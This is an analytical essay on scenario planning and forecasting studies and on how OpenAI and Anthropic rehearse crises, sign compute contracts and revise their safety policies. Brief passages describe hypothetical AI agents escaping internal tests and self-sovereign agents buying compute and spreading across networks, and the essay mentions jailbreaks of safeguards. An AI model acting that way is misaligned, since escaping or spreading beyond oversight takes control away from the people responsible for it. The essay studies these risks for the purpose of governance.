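Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, found that the correction can go much too far. He had experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. Beforehand, their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, according to Econlib's (2006) summary of the results in Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts had also raised their probabilities for events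 that didn't happen, so their forecasts got worse. Open-minded specialists in the subject made the biggest errors.

For example, a planner at an AI company might consider four things a rival could do next year, exactly one of which will happen. The numbers here are invented.

| The rival | Before | After imagining each in detail | Scaled back to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its present pace | 50% | 55% | 35% |
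| Agrees to slow down | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Speeds up sharply | 20% | 35% | 22% |
| Stops after a security breach | 10% | 28% | 18% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **158%** | **100%** |

Each number in the middle column looks reasonable by itself, so the planner may not notice the problem. Suppose a breach at the rival would cost the planner's own company $100 million. At a 10% probability, it is worth paying up to $10 million to avoid that loss, but at 28% it seems worth paying up to $28 million. Even if the column is scaled back to total 100%, the planner would still pay up to $18 million, because the exercise inflated the unlikely outcomes most.

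A better-controlled study, co-authored by Tetlock, is slightly more favorable to scenarios. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) recruited forecasters for a contest sponsored by American intelligence agencies and asked them questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. In the first year, they randomly assigned about 1,600 people to 45 minutes of training in scenarios, 45 minutes of training in probability, or no training.

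The researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened, and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. In the first week of a question, people who worked alone averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 after scenario training and 0.40 after probability training. In the middle two weeks, scenario training made no visible difference to their scores, while probability training cut the average from 0.40 to 0.36.

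Over the whole year, scenario training improved accuracy, but probability training improved it more. The researchers dropped scenario training in the second year. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, later found that less than an hour of training in avoiding common biases improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in each of four years.

The scenario training in the contest included a warning not to let probabilities add up to more than 100%. That may be why it helped, whereas Tetlock's earlier exercise did harm. A company that only wants better forecasts should still choose the probability training and put its forecasters in teams. By the last week of a question, untrained people in teams scored 0.22, compared with 0.31 for untrained people working alone (lower is better).

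### More flexible choices

A manager can make a better decision without better predictions, for instance by choosing a strategy that is easy to change. Phadnis and colleagues tested this in three one-day workshops at American transport agencies, where transport executives, planners and other experts judged investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. The experts gave their opinions online a few days beforehand, again after working in a group on one scenario, and again after hearing about all the scenarios.

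The experts' overall confidence didn't change. At a seaport, it averaged 81% both before and after the workshop, although 70% of the individual judgements shifted. Experts tended to become more favourable to investments that their group had found useful in its assigned scenario, and less favourable to those it had found wasteful. This result is partly circular, since the same experts supplied both the group's verdict and the individual opinions. Even so, it suggests that a company that prepared only with *AI 2027* might come to favour whatever would be useful in that scenario.

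In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency considered how firmly the government should commit itself. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and motorway corridors, they chose from four options, ranging from building specific projects (the least flexible) to setting money aside and deciding later (the most flexible). The least flexible option's share of the choices fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards. Most of the difference went to a more flexible option, which rose from 12% to 23%.

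This is the best evidence that scenarios affect real planners' choices, but it has serious weaknesses. The study had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have changed the choices as much. The experts learned from the questionnaire which options were more flexible, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The 351 pairs of answers came from only 27 people, yet the statistical test treated them as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

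In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied framing bias, another weakness in decision-making, which makes people choose differently when the same facts are worded as a loss instead of a gain. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than standard planning tools did. This comparison is valuable because most studies only compare scenarios with doing nothing. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, as Phadnis and colleagues note, and people who have just finished an elaborate exercise may well overrate the result.

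Flexibility also has drawbacks. Smit and Moraitis, as summarised by Chermack and colleagues, describe a choice between waiting, which keeps options open, and committing early, which can deter competitors. A transport agency has no rival trying to build the same port first, but an AI company that delays an order for chips may lose them to another buyer. The preference for flexibility that seems wise in Phadnis's workshop could therefore leave an AI company behind its rivals.

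Keeping options open would have fewer drawbacks in decisions that rivals can't exploit. A developer could avoid promising customers a new model by a fixed date, or borrow less against future profits, so that it can afford to stop if a safety test goes badly. These commitments last for years even though the technology changes in months, so they are more like building a port than releasing software. The benefit of flexibility therefore probably carries over to AI reasonably well.

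### Noticing sooner that a strategy has failed

Successful managers tend to keep doing what made them successful. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) tested whether scenarios help people change strategy. They used a business game in which the old strategy stopped working and players had to find a new one. Players who had imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, which made them more likely to switch to the winning one.

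The effect was smaller for players who had done very well with the old strategy. That is discouraging for AI companies, since the leading ones have grown enormously by training bigger models and releasing them quickly. Phadnis and colleagues found something similar in their first two workshops, where experts who worked through one scenario changed about 36% of the judgements they had been most certain of, but at least two thirds of the rest.

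*Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares an exercise that succeeded with one that failed, and argues that interviewing participants beforehand can help show whether an organisation is ready to listen. Warning signs include making excuses for a failing strategy, putting off a hard choice and leaving it to someone else. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but the interviews cost little to run.

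The briefing before a workshop also matters. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which managers, executives and postgraduates first saw a real but one-sided view of the business world. This could dramatically change the scenarios they wrote. Staff at one AI company read many of the same forecasts and talk mostly to each other, so they may start with a one-sided view even if nobody intended to give them one. A simple precaution would be to brief two groups differently and compare their scenarios.

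In principle, this benefit suits AI better than the other two do. Players in a business game get frequent results and have to react to them, which is closer to an AI company's situation than a 30-year transport plan is. But the evidence is still thin. Scores in a game make it fairly clear when a strategy is failing, whereas an AI company's revenue might be growing even though its safety strategy has stopped working without anyone noticing.

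### Joining scenarios to forecasts

*A Better Crystal Ball*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Tetlock and Peter Scoblic, a scholar of strategic foresight, proposed a way to combine scenario planning with forecasting. Scenario planners imagine futures that forecasters would never ask about, but they can't say which one is coming. Good forecasters can put accurate odds on events a few months away once someone tells them which events matter. Under the proposal, planners would write several contrasting scenarios, work out what they would expect to see soon if each were coming, and turn those early events into precise questions with deadlines. Forecasters would answer the questions and update their answers as news arrives.

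The questions are signposts, with the advantage that planners don't have to wait for the event. Take the dispute over whether AI is now steadily accelerating AI research at Anthropic or the company had a one-off improvement. A planner could ask whether Anthropic's capability index will rise faster in the first half of 2027 than in the second half of 2026. Suppose the planner thinks the chance is 70% if AI is driving the acceleration and 20% if the improvement was a one-off. If p is the probability of the first explanation, then

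forecast = 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p).

A forecast of 45% means that p is 50%. If the forecast rises to 60% in March, p has risen to 80%, and the company can start preparing before the index for June comes out. A good question has very different answers in the two scenarios, so it would not help to ask whether Anthropic's next model will beat its last one, because the answer is almost certainly yes in both.

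The result is only as accurate as the planner's two estimates. If the 70% should have been 60%, the same forecast in March would mean that p is 100%, and the planner would be certain for no good reason. Using several questions reduces this risk, as long as they don't all depend on the same data.

Scoring also makes mistakes harder to deny. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance, and that forecasters who are wrong often say the event nearly happened or will happen eventually. When forecasts have a number and a deadline, colleagues can see whose was closer. A spreadsheet would also make it obvious if the probabilities added up to 158%.

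The contest that Mellers and colleagues studied supports the forecasting half of this proposal. Its questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, about the range over which AI trends are still useful. But the researchers gave scenario training and probability training to different people, so their results can't show whether the two work better together. The proposal can't help with dangers that nobody has imagined, because nobody would ask forecasters about them.

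### Keeping up with a fast technology

Even good scenarios go out of date, and Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) argue in *Polyscene* that organisations can't realistically repeat a traditional workshop each time conditions change. They also say the evidence that workshops reduce bias is mixed. They built a program that instead generates scenarios from an analyst's description of the actors, what each wants and what each can do. The program finds the different outcomes that a limited number of events could produce.

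The program's first test started from the relations between six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Its scenarios included wars between 5 of the 15 possible pairs of countries, and those 5 included all three pairs that were at war at some point in the next five years. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three about 2% of the time. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

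The program did better than chance, but most people who follow the news would too. The researchers also wrote its rules after the events, so hindsight may have influenced which actions they included. A fair test would be to publish scenarios for 2027 now and check them later. The original test also doesn't show that reading the results would improve anyone's decisions. But being able to repeat the exercise in an afternoon would be an advantage for an AI company, whose assumptions about its rivals can be outdated within weeks.

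An AI developer could cheaply run its own trial of scenario planning. It makes many similar decisions, such as when to release a model or how much testing to pay for, so it could randomly assign some teams to prepare with scenarios and forecasting questions while others spend the same time on ordinary discussion. Within a year it could compare how often each group changed course in time and how accurate each group's predictions were. AI companies often find out about a bad release within days, whereas Shell had to wait years to learn whether a refinery was a mistake.

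## What AI companies rehearse and plan, set beside established practice

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic are working through scenarios for a catastrophe, according to an October 2026 report by Curi. Most of what outsiders know about these exercises comes from that report. The companies also make plans that run for decades, but those concern computing power, electricity and money.

### The day after

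Executives imagine a crisis, most likely a large cyberattack, that sets off a revolt against the AI industry. Curi writes that the crisis could begin when a swarm of AI agents escapes from a company's internal tests, or when a criminal finds an unexpected use for a model that anyone can buy.

A small version of the criminal case has already happened. An attacker allegedly used tools based on Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to steal data on tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. A company can therefore be drawn into a crisis that began with another developer's model, which an exercise limited to its own staff and models would probably miss.

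The planners' political assumptions are more detailed than their technical ones, at least in Curi's account. Before the November midterm elections, they assumed that victorious Democrats would move fast to shut AI down and then run into trouble. Congress might not understand the technology well enough. Slowing data centre construction could damage an economy that now depends on it, and criminals could still use the many capable models that people have already downloaded. The planners also expected Democrats to disagree among themselves, since some want to ban superintelligence or pause advanced AI while others prefer milder measures.

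These assumptions may all be right, but every one after the first is a reason a shutdown would fail, which is suspiciously convenient. A red team ought to begin with the case that a shutdown would succeed. One Democratic aide reminded Curi that Washington set party differences aside in the 2008 financial crisis and again during COVID.

The executive branch has also acted without waiting for Congress. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). The suspension lasted several weeks, and officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. A company that prepares mainly for a slow and divided Congress may be unprepared for this kind of executive action.

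The companies were nevertheless educating Congress, their main focus, well before October. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave a House committee's staff separate classified briefings about their latest models and the risks to critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Curi writes that executives see no chance of regulation at present but want to influence the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster.

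This is what Dewar calls a shaping action, and it could do some good, because officials will probably make poor decisions in a blackout if they are only then learning how AI agents work. But Curi's account doesn't cover who could switch off a model at night, how long that would take, or who would warn the hospitals that rely on it.

OpenAI may rehearse those things too. Its spokesperson told Curi that teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", while Anthropic declined to comment. Neither company has disclosed who takes part, how often they meet, or what they have changed as a result. Many people in the industry told Curi they expect a major event within six to twelve months. A company whose leaders share that expectation should rehearse every few weeks.

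Exercises run outside the companies are better documented. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a four-hour tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 people from government and industry, including OpenAI. After a second exercise that September, the agency published a playbook on how companies and government should share information about such incidents. The playbook is a modest result, and the exercises dealt with hours and days rather than years, but anyone can read what they produced.

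### Who does the long-range thinking

In June 2026 OpenAI hired Dean Ball, the architect of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team, according to *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026). Ball's title is head of strategic futures. According to a Chinese account, *OpenAI权力洗牌* (徐, 2026), he reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and his team drafts proposals for governments and works on internal questions, such as how OpenAI should oversee models that improve themselves.

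Ball has published at least one real scenario. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes his personal essay, in which "self-sovereign" AI agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks until they resemble "autonomous digital corporations, or even societies". This scenario would be a good subject for an exercise because it raises questions that OpenAI could answer now, such as whether the company would notice if one of its models opened a bank account, and whom it would call.

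In November, Ball (2026) warned in *The Silent Consensus* that one urgent problem after another makes it hard to think about where AI is heading, and that much AI policy will probably be made under these conditions. He was speaking for himself and about policy in general, but his own team seems to face the same risk because it also writes legislative proposals, which will always bring near-term deadlines. Andrew Marshall, by contrast, kept his Pentagon office out of daily business and left recommendations to others.

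Outsiders can't be sure which teams exist. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A company could settle this sort of question by publishing an organisation chart, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

### The "countries plan"

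The best-known example of OpenAI thinking about world politics dates from 2017. Page Hedley, an adviser on policy and ethics, suggested avoiding an AI arms race by creating an international body for cooperation on safety. Brockman reportedly proposed that OpenAI could instead get rich by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps in a bidding war for its technology.

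The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had considered a plan to pit world leaders against one another, a story retold in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. Staff called it the "countries plan". Anthropic's Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to fund OpenAI because not doing so would be dangerous. The company dropped the plan some months later, after employees threatened to quit, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*.

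OpenAI calls this description "ridiculous" and says that people at most discussed, at a high level, how to encourage cooperation between nations. The New Yorker says that it reviewed documents from the time and that the plan was popular with executives.

Two other reports support this account. *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* (Al-Sibai) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in an interview that several people had told him about a planned bidding war. *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (IBTimes UK, 2026) recounts a September 2026 report in The Atlantic that OpenAI had considered a plan for access to its future AGI involving the United States, China and Russia. Aschenbrenner's version is hearsay, and the two magazines may have spoken to some of the same people, so these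 are not three independent confirmations. But OpenAI accepts that some discussion took place, so the dispute is about how serious it was and what it was for.

If the New Yorker is right, the plan depended on governments choosing to bid for the technology when they could also steal it, ban it or seize the company. An afternoon's wargame with people playing Moscow and Washington would probably have exposed that weakness. Instead, employees filled the role of a red team by threatening to leave. That worked, but it is an unreliable safeguard because staff must find out about a plan and then risk their careers to oppose it. Hedley's suggestion looks much better in hindsight than Brockman's. It resembles the international inspectorate that Altman included among the endgames he described to staff nine years later.

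### Planning to 2045

Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power extend much further into the future than any of its published safety plans. An amended share prospectus of 10 November 2026 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and the rest, about half of the total, after that.

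Inter Capital, an investment site, describes the Amazon and Google deals behind some of these numbers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports the SpaceX terms from SpaceX's securities filing.

| Anthropic's supplier | Runs until | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 2036 | More than $100 billion of cloud computing, with up to 5 gigawatts of capacity |
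| Google and Broadcom | 2031, starting in 2027 | About 3.5 gigawatts of Google's AI chips |
| SpaceX | May 2029 | $1.25 billion a month, nearly $45 billion in all |

Other developers plan on a similar scale. In October 2025, Google agreed to buy electricity for 25 years from the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa, which its owner intends to restart in 2029. In November, OpenAI announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon.

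Safety plans have much shorter horizons. Anthropic promised to deliver the first version of its framework on the speed of research on 15 January 2027. The three companies' capability thresholds have no dates, because they apply whenever a model reaches them. OpenAI has published a target of March 2028 for a true automated AI researcher, but its framework sets no date for the safeguards such a system would need. A safeguard that takes fifteen months to build would have to be started this month to be ready by then.

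Part of this difference is reasonable. A power station takes years to build, and its owner wants a customer before starting, whereas a safety test designed now for the models of 2035 would be guesswork. The contracts are also less rigid than their totals suggest. Either side can end the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice, so at any time Anthropic is firmly committed to only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion. This is a sensible hedge of the kind Lempert's group would recommend.

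Even so, somebody at Anthropic must have thought about the 2030s to sign these contracts. The obligations are based on the assumption that customers will keep wanting this much AI, but Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that those customers can leave at any time. If demand slows, the fixed bills will sharply reduce the company's margins.

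The contracts could also help safety planners. Chips on order and data centres under construction are close to what Wack called predetermined. Planners could use them to estimate fairly well how much computing power the company will have in 2029, and therefore the largest model it could train. With the scaling laws, they could then estimate the model's loss and work out when its monitoring and security must be ready. The estimate would be rough, since the company may use the capacity to serve customers or may find better training methods, but it would at least let planners schedule safety work on the same timeline as purchasing.

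### Five questions, five organisations

The table below applies the five comparison questions to three developers, Shell and a typical Western military planning staff. "Not public" means only that outsiders don't know.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Shell | Military planning staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Several different futures?** | Yes, in its exercises; details not public | Three, published in 2023; any newer set not public | One set of assumptions; alternatives not public | Yes, usually two since 1989 | Yes, for different crises; mostly secret |
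| **Linked to decisions?** | Yes for model safeguards; effect of exercises not public | Yes for model safeguards, and a response for each 2023 future | Yes for model safeguards; otherwise not public | Sometimes, including a failed nuclear investment | Yes; plans assign forces and tasks |
| **Signposts?** | Capability thresholds; others not public | Capability thresholds; none to tell its 2023 futures apart | Capability thresholds; others not public | Informal; planners watched oil producers' policies | Lists of warning signs, mostly secret |
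| **Independent challenge?** | Outsiders test models; review of strategy not public | METR reviews some risk reports; review of strategy not public | Mainly its own judgement; review of strategy not public | Its own planners challenged managers | Red teams, though commanders can overrule them |
| **Repeated, with an owner and a budget?** | Strategic futures team since July 2026; schedule and budget not public | An officer owns the safety policy; schedule and budget for exercises not public | A council on AGI safety, as of 2025; schedule and budget not public | Yes, for more than fifty years, with several narrow escapes | Yes; permanent staff and regular exercises |

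The developers do best on signposts. A capability threshold with a stated consequence is more precise than any signpost Wack had, and a manager can't easily claim to have missed it. The developers' main weakness is that outsiders rarely seem to challenge their strategy. Outsiders test the models and sometimes the safety arguments, but there is no public sign that anyone independent tests the business plan, the expected behaviour of rivals, or the political assumptions in the "day after" exercises.

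The comparison favors Shell because historians have had decades to study its papers. In 1973, nearly every row of its column would have read "not public". Armed forces are more secretive than any AI company, but elected officials and some legislators can demand to see their plans. Nobody outside an AI company has a comparable right to see its crisis plans. Amodei's embedded evaluators might eventually fill that role if they have access to the company's decisions as well as its models.

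### Four futures for one decision

A developer could fill many of these gaps by testing one hard decision against several possible futures. One such decision is whether to wait when a new model has reached the company's highest threshold for automated AI research but the safeguards need another six months.

CFG, a European think tank, began its own AI scenarios with 25 uncertain factors that could change important decisions, then cut them to nine that were reasonably independent. Treating each as a yes or a no gives 512 (2^9) combinations. CFG discarded those that were implausible, inconsistent or unhelpful and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. The project ran from August 2024 to April 2025. One factor CFG dropped was a leading company crossing a threshold without the required safeguards. CFG thought it very uncertain whether such a company would stop or find a way to carry on.

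Two uncertainties are enough to show how the decision changes: whether the leading developers have accepted binding limits, and whether customers' spending keeps up with the computing bills. The usual two-by-two method combines them into four futures.

| | Spending keeps up | Spending falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding limits** | **Orderly queue.** Everyone waits, and existing products pay the bills | **Idle data centres.** Everyone waits, and some companies run short of cash |
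| **No limits** | **Rich race.** Waiting is affordable, but rivals may get ahead | **Desperate race.** Waiting loses customers that the company can't spare |

The published policies answer the question quite differently in the two rows.

| Future | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Orderly queue** | Waits as needed if all its close competitors have strong safeguards | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Needs a safety case before launch or large-scale internal use; no promise to halt development |
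| **Idle data centres** | Same; nothing on shortage of money | Same; nothing on shortage of money | Same; nothing on shortage of money |
| **Rich race** | Waits if it has a clear lead; otherwise would strongly consider it | Halts, but may lower its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable system without them | Same safety case; a 2025 version warned that adoption may depend on rivals |
| **Desperate race** | Same as in the rich race; nothing on shortage of money | Same; nothing on shortage of money | Same; nothing on shortage of money |

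OpenAI's answers come from the framework it is now rewriting, so they may not last. All three companies have considered what their rivals might do, but none of their policies changes if the company runs out of money. Formally, that is correct, because a safety rule that lapsed when revenue fell would be worthless. But a company can keep a promise to wait six months only if it can pay its suppliers during that time.

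Some invented numbers show how quickly this could matter. A developer spends $7 billion a month, of which $6 billion goes on computing, and has $30 billion in cash. If its monthly revenue is below its costs, it can last for

cash ÷ (monthly costs − monthly revenue)

months. In the orderly queue and the rich race it earns $8 billion a month, so it can wait indefinitely, provided that customers stay. With idle data centres its revenue falls to $4 billion. It loses $3 billion a month and lasts ten months, so it can finish the safeguards with four months to spare. In the desperate race, customers also leave for rivals with newer models and revenue falls to $2 billion. Now it loses $5 billion a month, and the money runs out just as the safeguards are ready. Any delay in the work would force it to choose between its safety policy and bankruptcy.

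With an exit clause like the one in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, a developer that gave notice on the first day would save $1.25 billion a month from the fourth month onwards and last seven months instead of six. A larger reserve would help more. Six months of Anthropic's computing obligations, at the rate for the coming year, come to about $35 billion. A developer could commit to holding enough cash or credit to cover its likely losses during a long delay, and auditors could check that more easily than most safety claims. For comparison, the training pause that OpenAI described after the break-in at Hugging Face lasted two weeks (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

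The grid leaves out the government, which I would add next in a real workshop. In October the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence, according to The Information's report on Altman's briefing. Adding a yes-or-no question about government intervention would make eight futures. In some of them, officials order the company to take its existing products offline during the delay, as they did to Anthropic in June, and the company loses its revenue as well as the new model. In others, they order it to continue because a Chinese rival is close behind. The developers' safety frameworks contain no instructions for responding to either order.

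## Do the plans hold when they are tested?

The safety frameworks are weak on governments and money, but they set out what a company will do when one of its models becomes dangerous. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to decide whether to take those steps. They sometimes followed a written plan, but at other times they improvised or changed the rule as their models came close to triggering it.

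### Anthropic's first stronger safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, mainly to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, explains that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It also had no proof that the risk was high, and it still had none nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial.

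This is the best example of a plan working. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had published an outline of the safeguards, including access checks, filters that scan requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of whatever gets through, and a procedure for dealing with new jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Karnofsky, who advised on carrying out the policy, doubts that Anthropic would have made its models so hard to jailbreak without such a policy. The filters sometimes block harmless requests from paying customers, and many departments had to help despite having other priorities. The company also published a report on how it met the standard. When someone later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues would point out that they'd have to explain the change in the next update.

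The security half went less smoothly. On 14 May, Anthropic amended its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic reasons that would-be weapon makers are more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft. Karnofsky says instead that stopping skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be true, but someone who read only the change log would conclude that the protection was unnecessary and wouldn't learn that Anthropic probably couldn't have provided it in time.

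### The end of the pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The promise appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), and many readers took it to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic's safety policy always let the company loosen its restrictions in some circumstances. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, traces how those circumstances widened. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if any rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.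 OpenAI's clause of April 2025 is similar but stricter, since the rival must actually have released the dangerous system. OpenAI would also have to announce any use of its clause, and the changes it published in 2026 tightened its safeguards. Anthropic never invoked its own clause and rewrote the whole policy instead.

Version 3.0, issued on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. It moved the most demanding safeguards, such as security against theft by hostile states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also removed the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for automated AI research, which a model would reach if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Crossing that threshold would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks earlier, the company had hesitantly judged that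 Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the threshold. In return, version 3.0 introduced regular risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and a public roadmap of safety goals.

The timing of the rewrite looks bad, but Karnofsky, who led it, says he had been pushing for it for about a year. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and people generally understood the old policy to require security against state-backed thieves once they were crossed. Karnofsky saw no way to build that security so quickly without pausing, possibly for years. Staff who assessed the models knew that declaring a threshold crossed could do the company great damage. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

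I find this the most convincing argument for changing the policy, but it doesn't show that Anthropic made the right change. If the penalty for a bad test result puts pressure on the people who do the testing, a company can reduce the penalty or give the testing to somebody else. Anthropic removed the penalty at once but moved towards outside review much more slowly. Version 3.0 required it only for a heavily redacted report on an extremely capable model.

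Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave Time magazine a simpler explanation. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky insists that the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws. The difference matters because design flaws are worth fixing even if a company has no rivals, whereas everyone could foresee the problem of rivals in 2023.

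Many readers felt that Anthropic had broken a promise. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to drop them. Another had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but not to remove the if-then commitments. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what.

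Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and then warmed to it, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody will keep. But they do identify a real loss, since a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies carrying on will attract much less attention. Anthropic also used to begin with strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals were careless, and now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

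Anthropic amended the new policy four more times in under five months. The table gives the main changes since the first version.

| Date | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's obligations |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at intervals of six months instead of three; wider escape clause; first threshold for AI research | Mixed |
| March 2025 | Research threshold split in two; new threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
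| May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | No pause commitment; lower research threshold removed; risk reports and roadmap added | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Research threshold clarified to mean doubled progress, not doubled productivity; Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews | Stricter on review |
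| May 2026 | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons revised | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Steady progress no longer meets the research threshold, even if AI is responsible for it; fewer employees must receive unredacted reports; redactions must be disclosed | Mostly looser |

Anthropic changed the research threshold in three of the five versions it issued in 2026. It explained in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which is plausible. But the July version took effect on July 8, and the company measured itself against the new definition in its next risk report, which assessed the models it had on July 15. Even if the new definition is better, the timing gives outsiders good reason to be suspicious.

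### A threshold declared in a share prospectus

In that risk report, published in August, Anthropic claimed that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR found that this understated the acceleration, since one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's private central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low.

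The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of this kind. "Less than 2" was therefore accurate but misleading, because a reader would assume a larger margin. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by 15 July, but most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

Anthropic made its next disclosures in its share prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the same paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of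 progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. One day before the declaration, Anthropic had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged, with some uncertainty, not to have met the threshold.

The policy worked well in one respect, by letting Anthropic act on an expected doubling. This is sensible because the research behind a jump in test scores is over by the time the scores appear, so a company that waited for them would always be late.

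Some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for this threshold were also under way. By April it had launched its "moonshot" security projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards, nearly three months early, and compared the system's results with those of outsiders rewarded for finding jailbreaks. The company had put these measures, and the rest of its plan for the threshold, in writing before the declaration.

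The declaration's other effects are much less clear. Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report again. The policy's conditional promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the research threshold. Anthropic declared that a trend had met the threshold, but didn't name a model. One of the promises also covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it might already be in force if the company has a clear lead. But the prospectus doesn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them, so an outsider can't tell whether the promise applies.

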